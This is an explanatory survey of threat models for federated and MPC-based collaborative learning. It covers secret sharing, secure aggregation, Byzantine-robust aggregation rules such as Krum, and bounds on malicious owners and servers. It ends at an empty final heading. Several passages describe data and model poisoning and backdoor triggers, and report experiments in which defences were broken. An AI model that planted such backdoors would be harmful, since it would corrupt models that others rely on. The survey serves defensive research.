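# Threat models for collaborative learning in which a fraction of data owners are malicious

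## Data owners, servers and what a threat model must state

Collaborative learning trains one machine learning model on data that several parties hold and do not want to pool openly. The parties may be millions of phone users whose typing would improve a keyboard's suggestions, or a few banks that each see part of the same fraud. Each party is a data owner, meaning a person, device or organisation that contributes training data or updates to the model. Because no one can inspect all the data, a malicious owner has some opportunity to try to spoil the model.

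A threat model is the set of assumptions about what an adversary can do. A security guarantee holds only against adversaries who fit those assumptions. In collaborative learning, the main assumption is usually a limit on how many parties the adversary controls. Throughout, the adversary may control at most t of the m data owners (the owner bound), and t/m is the malicious fraction. At most T of the N servers that do the computing may be corrupt (the server bound).

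### Federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the name federated learning for an arrangement in which the data stay on the owners' devices and only changes to the model travel. Their algorithm, federated averaging, repeats one round many times:

1. The server picks a random fraction of the owners and sends them the current model.
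2. Each selected owner k trains that model further on its own n_k examples, typically with several passes over the data.
3. The owner sends back the new model w_k, or its difference from the old one, which is the owner's update.
4. The server replaces the old model with the weighted average Σ (n_k / n) · w_k, where n is the total number of examples behind the average.

The function in step 4 is the aggregation rule, here a weighted mean, and it has two weaknesses. The first is that the server receives only the result of the training, so an owner can send anything of the right size. The second is in the weights. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2022) points out that the server cannot see the owners' data or even how much each owner has. If the server takes n_k on trust, an owner who claims ten times as many examples gets ten times the weight.

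Federated learning comes in two forms that have little in common beyond the algorithm. Cross-device learning runs among personal devices such as phones, and cross-silo learning runs among organisations such as hospitals. The figures below are typical ranges from the survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019).

| | Cross-device | Cross-silo |
|---|---|---|
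| Owners (m) | 1 million to 10 billion devices | 2 to 100 organisations |
| Selected per round | 50 to 5,000 devices | most or all |
| Repeat participation | usually once per model, if at all | round after round |
| Identity | the server does not address devices individually | the server knows each member by name |
| Relations between members | strangers | partners under contract, sometimes competitors |

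Huang, Huang and Liu (2022), in *Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, also say that a cross-silo group usually has no more than a hundred members. Contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software, so Shejwalkar and colleagues think an outsider is unlikely to take over a member. However, Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025), in *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, interviewed 21 people with experience of such projects and found that lack of trust between the organisations was one of the obstacles. The remedies on offer were legal contracts and a central coordinator.

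The meaning of a bound on malicious data owners depends on how many owners there are. A single malicious phone among ten million is a negligible fraction, but if one of ten hospitals is malicious, the fraction is 10%, and that hospital can attack in every round.

### Secret sharing and outsourced computation

In ordinary federated learning there is one server, so N = 1 and T is either 0 or 1. A different arrangement splits the computation among several servers so that no single server has to be fully trusted. It uses secure multi-party computation (MPC), protocols by which several parties compute a function of their private inputs and learn only the output. Escudero (2022), in *An Introduction to Secret-Sharing-Based Secure Multiparty Computation*, gives the example of companies that want to know whether they pay men and women equally on average without showing anyone their payrolls. A study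 of this kind took place in Boston.

The basic tool is secret sharing, which splits a value into pieces, called shares, so that too few shares together reveal nothing about it. Suppose an owner wants three servers to hold the number 42 without any of them learning it. All arithmetic is modulo 1,000, so only the last three digits count. The owner draws two random numbers, say 317 and 588, and then picks 137 as the third so that the total is 42 (317 + 588 + 137 = 1,042). Each server gets one number. If two servers combine their shares, say 317 and 588, every possible secret still fits equally well, because the missing share could be anything from 0 to 999.

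A second owner splits the number 30 into 665, 209 and 156. Each server adds the two shares it holds and announces the result: 982, 797 and 293. These add up to 2,072, so the secrets sum to 72 modulo 1,000, and no server has seen either 42 or 30. Addition is easy, but multiplication requires the servers to exchange messages. Training a model takes an enormous number of multiplications, and these exchanges are the source of MPC's overhead.

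The example protects the secrets against any two of the three servers, but it needs all three to recover anything. Shamir's scheme lets the designer choose the threshold. The owner picks a line with a random slope whose height at x = 0 is the secret, such as 42 + 5x, and gives each server one of the heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 47, 52 and 57 (in practice modulo a prime number). Any two points determine the line and therefore the secret. A single point reveals nothing, because a line through it could have any height at x = 0. The secret is therefore private for T = 1, and it can still be recovered if one server is lost. Curves of higher degree raise the threshold.

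A value of T means little without knowing how a corrupt server behaves. A semi-honest server follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it sees. A malicious server may deviate in any way. If the first server in the addition example announces 983 instead of 982, the total comes out as 73 and nobody can detect the error. So although the protocol withstands two semi-honest servers out of three, a single malicious server can make its result incorrect. Protocols that withstand malicious servers add checks on the shares, which require more computation and communication.

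*SafeNet* (Chaudhari, Jagielski and Oprea, 2022) describes how to train models with multi-party computation (MPC), an approach usually called secure outsourced computation. Each of the m owners splits its dataset into shares and sends one to each of the N servers, which run an MPC protocol to train a model on the shares. The trained model also exists only as shares, so the servers must cooperate again to make a prediction. The paper's experiments use two, three or four servers, one of them corrupt. In the variant it proposes, each owner trains a model locally and splits that model into shares instead of the data, and the servers take a majority vote among the models. In both versions an owner contributes once, whereas an owner in federated averaging may contribute in many rounds.

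### Secure aggregation

Federated learning with a single server can get some of this protection from secure aggregation, a protocol by which the server learns the sum of the owners' updates and nothing else about them. This matters because an update can reveal raw data. McMahan and colleagues note that for some simple text models the non-zero entries of an update reveal exactly which words the user has typed. In the common version of secure aggregation, described in *Secure Weighted Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2020), every pair of owners agrees on a random mask, which one of them adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose three owners have updates 5, 7 and 9, and the masks are 20 for owners one and two, 4 for owners one and three, and 11 for owners two and three. If the lower-numbered owner in each pair adds the mask, the server receives 29, −2 and −6. The server can't work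 out an owner's update from that owner's number alone, but the three numbers add up to 21, the sum of the original updates.

Avent and colleagues expect 5% or more of the devices in a round to fail or drop out, and a missing device leaves masks that no longer cancel. *Information Theoretic Secure Aggregation with User Dropouts* (2021) therefore requires the server to recover the sum of the surviving owners' inputs without knowing beforehand who will drop out. Owners usually secret-share the seeds of their masks with one another, so that enough survivors can help the server remove the uncancelled masks. Each owner also adds a mask of its own to protect its update if its phone is slow rather than missing. Without this mask, the update could be exposed if it arrived after the other owners had revealed the phone's pairwise seeds. Researchers are still studying the recovery step. In the scheme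 of *Fundamental Limits of Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation with User Dropouts in Federated Learning* (2026), survivors send only as many unmasking messages as the actual number of dropouts requires, whereas a fixed scheme would prepare for the worst case every time.

The recovery threshold is a bound in its own right. A server in league with that many owners can rebuild anyone's masks.

### Exact answers from poisoned inputs

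None of these protocols checks whether an input is true. If the second owner in the addition example shares 900 instead of the true figure, 30, the servers add their shares and get 942. This is the correct sum of the two inputs, and no server deviated and no secret leaked, but the answer is useless. A server could not have noticed the false input, because shares of 900 look just as random as shares of 30.

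The standard definition of MPC security allows a secure protocol to output a poisoned model. Cryptographers compare a protocol with an ideal world in which a trusted party collects the inputs, computes the function and returns the result. The protocol is secure if an adversary can gain nothing by attacking it that they could not also gain in the ideal world. A trusted party that trains on poisoned data also produces a poisoned model, so a protocol that outputs the same model meets the definition. Chaudhari and colleagues tested poisoning attacks with one malicious owner out of 20 (t/m = 5%). Their backdoor attack succeeded 100% of the time and their targeted attack more than 83% of the time, and neither attack was detectable from ordinary accuracy figures.

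Secure aggregation can make it harder to defend against malicious data owners. *SAFELearning* (2021) observes that because the protocol hides each local model, an attacker can submit any erroneous parameters. A server that receives only the sum of the models cannot drop outliers or take a median.

Malicious owners can attack in two ways. In data poisoning, the adversary changes an owner's training data, for instance by flipping labels, but the training software runs as intended. In model poisoning, the adversary directly chooses the update or model that the owner submits. Model poisoning is stronger, and Shejwalkar and colleagues illustrate why with a function that returns the larger of two numbers. Its slope with respect to either input is always 0 or 1, so no poisoned example can produce a slope of 1,000, but an adversary who writes the update by hand can enter that value. Model poisoning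 also requires more access. On a phone, the adversary must break into the device, whereas data poisoning only requires control of what the device records. In the outsourced setting, the protocol determines which attacks are possible, since owners who share datasets can poison only data, while owners who share finished models can submit any model.

Attacks also differ in aim. An untargeted attack lowers overall accuracy. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that a drop from 85% to around 80% would be hard to spot in a real service, because the operator would not know the model could have reached 85%. A targeted attack changes the output only on chosen inputs. A backdoor attack changes the output whenever a trigger pattern is present. For example, a small visual mark could make the model label any green car as a bird. Avent and colleagues treat "targeted" and "backdoor" as synonyms, so figures for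 "targeted attacks" are not always comparable between papers.

### The checklist

A complete threat model for collaborative learning states the following.

- Who may be corrupt, and how many. This means a value for t of m and for T of N, and whether corrupt servers are semi-honest or malicious. Many analyses require t to be below m/2, since a server that cannot tell owners apart has no ground for siding with an honest half against an equally large malicious one. The statement should also cover fake owners (Sybils), identities that the adversary creates in order to join. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that production systems already keep these out.
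- Whether malicious owners can poison data only, or the submitted model as well.
- Whether the attack is untargeted, targeted or a backdoor.
- What the adversary knows. In federated learning the server sends the model to every participant, so most papers assume that the adversary can read its parameters. Knowledge of the aggregation rule and of the honest owners' data are separate assumptions, and the last is much harder to justify.
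- When the adversary chooses its victims. Chaudhari and colleagues fix the set of corrupt servers before the protocol starts, which is the static case. An adaptive adversary picks during the run, after seeing some of the messages. If a protocol hands the work to a small, randomly drawn committee of servers, a static adversary will probably miss most of the committee, and an adaptive one can wait for the draw.
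- Who may collude. Malicious owners may coordinate within a round or pass information to those selected later. They may also side with the server, a case that *Setup Once, Secure Always* (2025) includes because such a coalition could expose the update of a chosen owner. Some coalitions are beyond any protocol's help. In the masking example a server that works with the first two owners subtracts 5 and 7 from 21 and has the third owner's 9.
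- What the guarantee is: that honest owners' data stay private, that the servers compute the agreed function correctly, or that the resulting model still predicts well.

The last item determines which bound matters. In the outsourced setting, privacy during the computation and correctness depend on T, but no value of T, not even zero, ensures that a model trained on poisoned data predicts well. That requires a limit on t and a training method that tolerates t bad contributions, which is why Chaudhari and colleagues bound the adversary in both groups at once. In single-server federated learning, one guarantee can also combine the bounds. Avent and colleagues describe a privacy guarantee that holds against an adversary who sees everything on the server and controls up to a given fraction of the owners. Their example also states that a weaker level of privacy remains if the adversary exceeds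 that fraction. Few bounds come with such a statement, and without one a reader does not know whether t + 1 malicious owners would reduce the protection slightly or remove it entirely.

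## The view that any minority of owners may behave arbitrarily

Much of the research on malicious data owners bounds their number only by requiring that honest owners outnumber them (t < m/2). The malicious owners know the aggregation rule and the honest owners' updates, can coordinate, and may send any update. Researchers call this arbitrary behaviour Byzantine, after a thought experiment about an army with traitors among its generals. Researchers normally assume that the server is trusted (T = 0).

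The assumption covers accidents as well as attacks. *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) lists software bugs, network delays, biased local data and attackers as causes of Byzantine failure. *OptiGradTrust* (Karami, Ghassemi and colleagues, 2025) adds hospitals with poor imaging equipment or too few labelled scans. A server can't tell a broken scanner from sabotage, and under this assumption it doesn't have to, but every faulty owner counts toward t.

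Under this assumption, the defender also does not have to guess the attacker's method. Attackers have evaded defences that check for a single symptom. Shome and Eiers (2026), in *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning*, describe one attack that keeps every number in the update within a plausible range, and another that stays as close to the honest updates as they are to one another. Neither produces an obvious outlier. A guarantee that holds whatever t updates the attackers send covers both attacks and any not yet published. Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hammer and Anvil*, compare this to cryptographic design, where a scheme that withstands the strongest adversary also withstands every weaker one.

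### Why the limit is one half

Suppose that half of the owners report 0 and the other half report 100. The true value could be 0, with the first group honest, or 100, with the second group honest. The server receives the same reports in both cases, so it must give the same answer. Whatever number it picks, the distances from that number to 0 and to 100 add up to at least 100, so the error in one of the two cases is at least 50. If the second group reports a million instead, the error in one case is at least 500,000. Choosing between the two reports by coin toss doesn't help, because the average error is still half the gap in either case.

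The argument for requiring an honest majority assumes that the server has only the owners' reports. A server with clean data of its own could use it to judge which reports to trust, so some researchers would replace the assumption of an honest majority with checks against that data.

If fewer than half of the owners are malicious, taking the median of all reports keeps the error bounded for a single number. At least half of the reports lie at or below the median, so at least one of those is honest, and the same is true of the reports at or above it. The median therefore lies between two honest values, whatever the malicious owners report. They can still push it to the edge of the honest range. If three honest owners report 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 and two malicious owners report 100, the median is 1.1. That is harmless here because the honest values are close together, but when honest owners differ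 a lot, the tolerable fraction of malicious owners falls below one half.

### Contaminated data and the breakdown point

Statisticians worked with bad data of unknown origin long before federated learning. In the 1960s, Peter Huber modeled imperfect measurements with the mixture F = (1 − ε)Φ + εH. A measurement comes from a normal distribution Φ with probability 1 − ε and from an unknown distribution H with probability ε. Huber's best estimator for this model treats small deviations as the mean does and large ones as the median does. The switching point depends on ε, so the statistician has to know the share of bad data in advance.

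Huber's contamination model is milder than the Byzantine one because the distribution H does not depend on the good data, whereas malicious owners in the Byzantine model can choose their updates after seeing the honest ones. Also, ε is an average rate, while t is a cap. If each of 20 owners has a 10% chance of being bad, the expected number of bad owners is two, but there will be three or more about a third of the time.

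If five owners report 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 100, and the last owner is malicious, the result depends heavily on the aggregation rule.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean | 20.8 |
| Median | 1.0 |
| Trimmed mean (drop the lowest and the highest value, then average) | about 1.03 |

If the malicious owner reports a million instead of 100, the mean rises to about 200,000 and the other two results do not change.

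The breakdown point measures this difference. Davies and Gather, in *The Breakdown Point*, trace the concept to work by Hampel in 1968 and 1971, and its simple finite-sample version to Donoho and Huber in the early 1980s. *Breakdown and Groups* defines the finite-sample version as the smallest fraction k/m such that changing k of the m values can move the estimate arbitrarily far. For five values, this is 1/5 for the mean, 2/5 for the trimmed mean above and 3/5 for the median. As m grows, the breakdown point approaches zero for the mean and one half for the median. Some textbooks instead use the largest fraction that cannot move the estimate arbitrarily far, which is 2/5 for the median of five values.

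A high breakdown point isn't enough by itself. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) point out in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* that a server which always outputs zero is immune to every malicious owner but useless.

Huber (1984), in *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators*, proved that a family of estimators reaches one half, as the median does. Each estimator chooses the number with the smallest total penalty, where each value adds a penalty that grows with its distance from that number. The result holds if the pull of a value never weakens with distance and never exceeds some maximum. The mean has no such maximum because its penalty is the squared distance, so a value ten times as far away pulls ten times as hard. When the pull is capped, t malicious owners can't outpull m − t honest ones until t reaches half of m.

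### The Byzantine generals

The name "Byzantine" comes from distributed computing, as does a stricter limit on the fraction of malicious participants. In 1982 Lamport, Shostak and Pease asked in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* how the loyal generals of an army can agree on a plan by messenger if some of the generals are traitors. This is difficult because a traitor can tell different generals different things.

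Three generals can't cope with even one traitor. Suppose a commander orders two lieutenants to attack or retreat, and the lieutenants tell each other which order they received. Lieutenant 1 hears "attack" from the commander, while Lieutenant 2 claims to have heard "retreat". If Lieutenant 2 is the traitor, Lieutenant 1 must obey the loyal commander and attack. But the commander may instead be the traitor and have sent the lieutenants different orders. Lieutenant 1 hears the same messages in both cases, so he attacks in both. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 retreats when the commander tells him to retreat. A traitorous commander can therefore make the two loyal lieutenants do opposite things.

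The problem can be solved with a fourth general. Each of the three lieutenants passes on the order he received, and each obeys the majority of the three versions. If one lieutenant lies, the other two still see a majority for the commander's actual order. If the commander lies, all three lieutenants see the same three versions and reach the same decision. In general, t traitors require at least 3t + 1 generals, so fewer than a third may be traitors. Lamport and colleagues proved the same limit for generals who only have to attack within ten minutes of one another. The limit therefore also applies to owners who would accept nearly identical models.

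A trusted server prevents owners from sending conflicting messages to one another, because each owner sends one update to the server and the server sends the same new model to everybody. A tie between two equal groups is still possible, but the server can tolerate any minority of malicious owners. If the owners had to agree among themselves without a server, fewer than a third of them could be malicious.

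Unforgeable signatures also solve the agreement problem for any number of traitors. A commander who signs two different orders is exposed as soon as the lieutenants compare them. However, signatures do not remove the one-half limit on false data. Lamport and colleagues note that a faulty input device may supply meaningless values, and that their protocols only ensure that all processors use the same value. The processors still need a majority vote or a median to combine the inputs of several devices.

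Some systems need both limits. *DP2Guard* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a scheme for industrial devices in which two servers combine the updates and a blockchain records the results. It assumes that at most half of the devices are malicious, but that more than two thirds of the blockchain nodes are honest.

### Weighted averages and Krum

Federated averaging fails at t = 1. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, an earlier version of the conference paper, prove that this is true of every linear rule, meaning any rule that multiplies each update V_i by a fixed non-zero weight λ_i and adds up the results. Let U be the output that the malicious owner wants. If that owner sends

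V_m = (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λ_{m−1}V_{m−1}) / λ_m,

the honest updates cancel and the output is exactly U. In the five-owner example, the honest reports add up to 4.0 and each weight is 1/5. A malicious owner who wants the average to be −3 sends −19. An owner who doesn't know the other reports can't hit a target exactly but can still ruin the average with a large enough number. Secure aggregation, which also outputs a sum, has the same weakness unless something else restricts what owners can submit.

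A natural alternative is to pick the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. This rule withstands one malicious owner but not two who cooperate. Suppose five honest owners report 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, and two malicious owners report 595 and 100. The 595 moves the mean of all seven numbers to 100, which is what the other malicious owner reported. The rule picks 100 because the mean is always the point with the smallest total squared distance to the numbers.

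Another option is to examine every group of m − t updates and keep the most compact one. This is robust but slow, because with 100 owners, 40 of them malicious, there are more than 10²⁸ such groups.

Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues propose, scores each update only by its closest neighbours:

1. The server computes the squared distances between all pairs of updates.
2. For each update, it adds up the m − t − 2 smallest distances to other updates. This is the update's score.
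3. It uses the update with the lowest score and ignores the rest.

In the example, m = 7 and t = 2, so each score covers three neighbours. A report of 1.0 scores 0.01 and the report of 100 scores more than 29,000, so Krum picks 1.0. A variant called Multi-Krum averages several low-scoring updates, so more owners contribute to the result.

Krum requires 2t + 2 < m, which is slightly stricter than requiring an honest majority. With 20 owners it tolerates at most 8 malicious ones, whereas the one-half limit would allow 9. Krum may select a malicious update, so the proof has to show that such an update can't be far from the honest ones. At most t of its m − t − 2 neighbours can be malicious, so at least m − 2t − 2 are honest. The requirement keeps this number positive, since otherwise Krum could select a malicious update whose neighbours were all malicious.

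The proof also needs the honest updates to be accurate. Each honest owner sends an estimate of the gradient, the slope of the model's error with respect to each parameter. All these estimates must come independently from the same distribution, and their typical distance from the true gradient must be less than 1/η of the gradient's length, where

η = √( 2 · [ m − t + ( t(m − t − 2) + t²(m − t − 1) ) / (m − 2t − 2) ] ).

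Krum's head count permits eight malicious owners out of 20, but its guarantee is demanding at that level. With 20 owners, η is about 6.5 if one is malicious and about 28 if eight are, so the honest owners' noise must stay below 15% of the gradient's length in the first case and below 3.5% in the second. Owners can reduce the noise by using more examples per update, but it falls only with the square root of that number, so tolerating eight malicious owners instead of one takes about 19 times as many examples. The requirement also becomes harder to meet as training progresses, because the gradient shrinks near the optimum.

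Krum guarantees only that its output points, on average, in roughly the direction of the true gradient, and that the output's random variation is limited. *AGGREGATHOR* (2019) calls this weak resilience because training settles on a final model, but malicious owners may strongly influence which one.

### Error rates for the median and the trimmed mean

Yin and colleagues asked how accurate a model can be when some owners are malicious. In their method, the server takes the median or the trimmed mean of the gradients separately for each parameter. The trimmed mean drops the largest and smallest fraction β of the values and averages the rest.

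One experiment compared the plain mean of the machines' gradients with the median and the trimmed mean. It divided 60,000 images of handwritten digits randomly among 40 machines, two of which (5%) had wrong labels, with each 0 turned into a 9, each 1 into an 8 and so on. For a simple linear classifier, the plain mean gave 88.0% accuracy without the attack and 76.8% with it. Under attack, the median reached 87.2% and the trimmed mean 86.9%. The plain mean lost 11 points even though the malicious machines sent gradients of moderate size.

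Their theory explains what robustness costs. Let each owner hold s examples. Ignoring constants, logarithms and the number of parameters, the distance between the learned model and the best possible one is

- (t/m)/√s + 1/√(ms) for the trimmed mean, if β is a fixed multiple of t/m, and
- (t/m)/√s + 1/√(ms) + 1/s for the median.

In the first term, 1/√s is the random error in one owner's data. Malicious owners can hide within that error, and their effect is proportional to their share of the owners. The second term is the ordinary sampling error of all ms examples together and would exist without an attack. The third term arises because the median of a skewed distribution differs from its mean. The table gives the size of each term when 10% of the owners are malicious.

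| Term | 100 organisations with 10,000 examples each | 2,500 phones with 100 examples each |
|---|---|---|
| (t/m)/√s, malicious owners | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 1/√(ms), sampling error | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| 1/s, lopsided data (median only) | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

Recruiting more phones would reduce only the middle row. If the malicious fraction stays the same, the damage falls only when each owner has more data. Yin and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid this, because the first two terms are a lower limit for any algorithm. Their proof uses a version of Huber's model in which each machine is Byzantine with a fixed probability. The trimmed mean matches the limit for problems with a single bowl-shaped minimum, and so does the median if each owner has at least about as many examples as there are owners. Neural networks do not have this shape, so for them the theory guarantees only a model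 at which the true gradient is small.

This theory is hard to apply in practice because its conditions depend on the number of parameters, d. The theorem for the median requires t/m + √(d·log(…)/(m − t)) to be below one half, where the logarithm grows slowly with the amount of data, so there must be more than four times as many honest owners as parameters. The digit classifier has about 7,850 parameters, so the theorem requires over 30,000 honest owners, while the experiment had 38. The median worked anyway, which suggests that the condition is much stricter than necessary, but the proof doesn't cover that experiment or modern networks, which have far more parameters.

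For the trimmed mean, the error itself depends on d, the number of model parameters. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) shows that some loss of this kind is unavoidable for rules that treat each parameter separately. If the honest gradients are known only to have bounded variance in every direction, the error of the median and the trimmed mean grows with √d, which is 1,000 for a model with a million parameters. Better estimators avoid this factor.

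### Setting t

A server never observes t, but some aggregation rules need a value for it. The trimmed mean uses t to set β, and Krum uses it to set the number of neighbours, while the median doesn't require it.

If t is too low, malicious values can distort the result. Suppose two of five owners are malicious and the reports are 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 100 and 100. A trimmed mean that drops one value at each end gives 34, while one that drops two gives 1.0. Krum can fail in a similar way. Suppose six honest owners report 0 and three malicious owners report 100, 400 and 400. If the server sets t = 0, Krum scores each report against its seven nearest neighbours. Every honest report then has two malicious neighbours and scores 170,000, while the report of 100 scores 150,000 and is selected. With the correct value, t = 3, Krum uses four neighbours, so the honest reports score zero and one of them is selected.

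Setting t too high is usually safer than setting it too low, but it makes the trimmed mean discard more honest values than necessary. Yin and colleagues allow β to be any upper limit on the malicious fraction, provided β is below one half, but their error bound grows with β/(½ − β). Raising β from 5% to 40% makes the part of the bound that comes from malicious owners 36 times as large, even if the true fraction is still 5%. For Krum, setting t so high that it violates 2t + 2 < m is dangerous. With nine owners and t = 6, Krum would score each update by its distance to a single neighbour, so two malicious owners who sent identical updates would both get the best possible score of zero. Honest updates are almost never identical, so Krum would select one of the malicious updates.

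Han and colleagues make the same complaint about DnC, a filter that removes owners whose updates stand out along a suspicious direction. DnC needs the number of malicious owners, t, in advance, which limits its practical use. Shome and Eiers propose CRAFT, which doesn't need t in advance but still requires it to be below m/2. The server compresses each update, measures what the compression changes, and gives less weight to owners whose results lie far from those of the majority.

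### The bounds in recent papers

Papers from 2025 and 2026 still use the one-half limit or something near it, though they justify it in different ways.

| Paper | Setting | Bound | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fenaux and colleagues (2025) | backdoor attacks, 20 owners | t ≤ (m − 1)/2 in general, at most 8 of 20 in the experiments | a common assumption in the field, tightened to meet Krum's condition |
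| Han and colleagues (2025) | industrial devices, two servers and a blockchain | at most half of the devices, and fewer than a third of the blockchain nodes | an assumption for the devices, standard practice for the blockchain |
| Karami and colleagues (2025) | hospitals | at most 30%, with an honest majority | described as realistic |
| Shome and Eiers (2026) | attacks on overall accuracy, honest server | t < m/2, with 9 of 25 malicious in the tests | a malicious majority could define what the server regards as normal |

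Only Shome and Eiers explain why the limit is one half. The limit of Han and colleagues, taken literally, allows exactly half of the devices to be malicious, and in that case no rule based on the updates alone can work. The 30% of Karami and colleagues is a judgement about how many hospitals might misbehave, while one half is a mathematical limit on what any server could tolerate. Researchers who study deployed systems object that even much smaller fractions are unrealistic when the owners are millions of phones.

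CRAFT's test results against attacks on overall accuracy are encouraging. With 36% of the owners malicious, it had the best accuracy in 7 of 18 combinations of dataset and attack, and was within 1.7 percentage points of the best method in the other 11. However, the owners in these tests had similar data, and the tests did not include backdoor attacks.

Backdoors are harder to defend against. Fenaux and colleagues attacked 13 existing defences, including Krum, with an adversary who sees the honest updates and knows the defence in full. They broke all of them with at most 4 malicious owners out of 20, and some with only one. This is well below the 8 that Krum permits. Krum's proof still holds, but it only guarantees that the output stays close to the true gradient, and a backdoor can fit within a small deviation. Fenaux and colleagues argue that any defence of this type has the same weakness,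 because the server can't learn without accepting updates that differ a little from the rest. Their own defence overcame this weakness in every setting they tested, but the server needs a small set of clean data to retrain the model after each round.

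## The view that owners and servers each need their own bound

The aggregation rules in the previous section run on a server that everyone trusts and that sees each owner's update. Competing banks may not have such a server, and splitting their data among several servers doesn't stop an owner from submitting false data. Chaudhari and colleagues therefore set one bound on the number of corrupt owners and another on the number of corrupt servers. Earlier work on training with secure multiparty computation had assumed that the adversary controlled none of the datasets.

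The adversary in this threat model can poison the data of at most t of the m owners and corrupt at most T of the N servers. It can coordinate the poisoned owners, for example by making them all insert the same backdoor trigger. The corrupt servers may be semi-honest or malicious, depending on the MPC protocol. A single adversary controls both groups, so poisoned owners and corrupt servers can collude.

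In this threat model, poisoned owners can't interfere with the servers' computation after they share their inputs, and they can never influence the honest owners. A poisoned owner therefore can't adjust its attack as training proceeds.

### What a secure training protocol must achieve

The cryptographic half of the definition compares the real protocol with the ideal world described earlier, where a trusted party does the computation and corrupt servers see no messages. A security proof constructs a simulator, a program that invents messages for the corrupt servers without knowing the honest owners' data. An observer called the environment, which chooses the inputs and sees the outputs, then tries to tell whether it is in the real or the ideal world. The protocol is secure if, for every adversary within the bound T, there is a simulator for which the environment practically cannot tell the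 two worlds apart.

In the earlier addition example, two of the servers held 317 and 588 as shares of the secret 42. A simulator for these two servers only has to draw two random numbers. Nobody can distinguish these numbers from the real shares, which were also random, so the real shares reveal nothing about 42.

Cryptographers call the trusted party's task the ideal functionality. Chaudhari and colleagues define one for training on data that may be poisoned. It takes a dataset D_i and an auxiliary input a_i from each owner, computes

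O = f(D₁, …, D_m, a₁, …, a_m),

where f is the training algorithm, and gives each server its share of the result O. The functionality does not check whether any D_i is genuine, so any resistance to poisoning has to come from f. A training protocol is secure against the joint adversary if it meets two requirements:

1. It securely computes this functionality when the adversary controls up to T servers.
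2. The resulting model classifies new examples correctly with high probability when up to t owners are poisoned.

Ordinary MPC training meets only the first requirement. The two requirements have separate proofs, and the limit on t does not depend on T, so exceeding each bound has different consequences. If t + 1 owners are malicious, the honest owners' data stay private during the computation, but the predictions may be wrong. If T + 1 servers are semi-honest, they may be able to reconstruct the data, but the predictions are unaffected. If those servers are malicious, they may also be able to change the predictions, even if every owner is honest.

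Chaudhari and colleagues write out proofs for semi-honest servers and state that the argument extends to malicious ones. The difference matters in practice because servers that owners assume to be semi-honest may deviate from the protocol. *Covert Attacks on Machine Learning Training in Passively Secure MPC* (2025) studies this case.

### Where the server bound comes from

The possible values of T come from general theorems about MPC. *A Full Proof of the BGW Protocol for Perfectly-Secure Multiparty Computation* lists what users want from such a protocol. Nobody should learn more than the output, the output should be correct, no party should be able to base its input on another's, and all parties should receive the output. *From Fairness to Full Security in Multiparty Computation* (Cohen, Haitner and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two versions of this last property. A protocol is fair if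 the adversary can stop it only before learning anything new, and fully secure if the adversary can't prevent honest parties from getting their output.

| Corrupt servers | What a protocol can guarantee |
|---|---|
| T < N/3 | full security, with no chance of error |
| T < N/2 | full security except for a tiny chance of error, if the servers have a broadcast channel |
| T ≤ N − 1 | privacy and correctness, but in general the adversary can stop the protocol, possibly after seeing the output |

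The first two rows follow Escudero and Fehr's *On Fully-Secure Honest Majority MPC without n² Round Overhead*. The third follows Cohen and Lindell's *Fairness Versus Guaranteed Output Delivery in Secure Multiparty Computation* (2016), which notes that neither fairness nor guaranteed output is always possible without an honest majority.

Secret sharing explains the limit of one half. If a protocol is private against T servers, any T shares together reveal nothing. If exactly half of the servers are corrupt, the honest half also holds too few shares to recover the result, so the corrupt half can block recovery by withholding its shares. With an honest majority, the honest servers hold at least T + 1 shares and can finish without the others.

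The limit of one third arises because a malicious server may also send a wrong share. In the earlier example of Shamir's scheme, three servers held 47, 52 and 57, which are points on the line 42 + 5x. If the third server reports 60, the points no longer lie on a line, so the other servers notice the error. But each pair of points gives a different secret (42, 40.5 or 36), and the servers can't tell which is right. A fourth server with the share 62 lets them identify the correct secret, because 47, 52 and 62 lie on one line and no other three of the four points do. If T is between a third and a half of N, the servers need more evidence, such as tags on the shares that a cheater can forge only with tiny probability.

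Choosing the largest T gives up the guarantee of an output. Protocols for an honest majority keep that guarantee, but Ishai, Kushilevitz and colleagues point out that these protocols lose all security once the majority is corrupt. Owners have to decide whether they are more worried about a blocked computation or a corrupt majority that can read everything.

The choice also affects how long training takes. Chaudhari and colleagues measured the times below with T = 1. Each is the time ordinary MPC training takes for one pass over the training data, for a simple classifier that tells handwritten ones from sevens.

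| Servers | Behaviour of the corrupt server | Time per pass |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | semi-honest | 152 s |
| 3 | semi-honest | 2.6 s |
| 3 | malicious | 33 s |
| 4 | malicious | 5.3 s |

Training is 58 times slower with two servers, where there is no honest majority, than with three. Protecting against a malicious server adds less overhead with four servers than with three, but the owners then need to find a fourth independent operator. The values of N and T in these experiments reflect which protocols exist and run efficiently, not how many operators are likely to be corrupt.

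### Helen, where the owners are the servers

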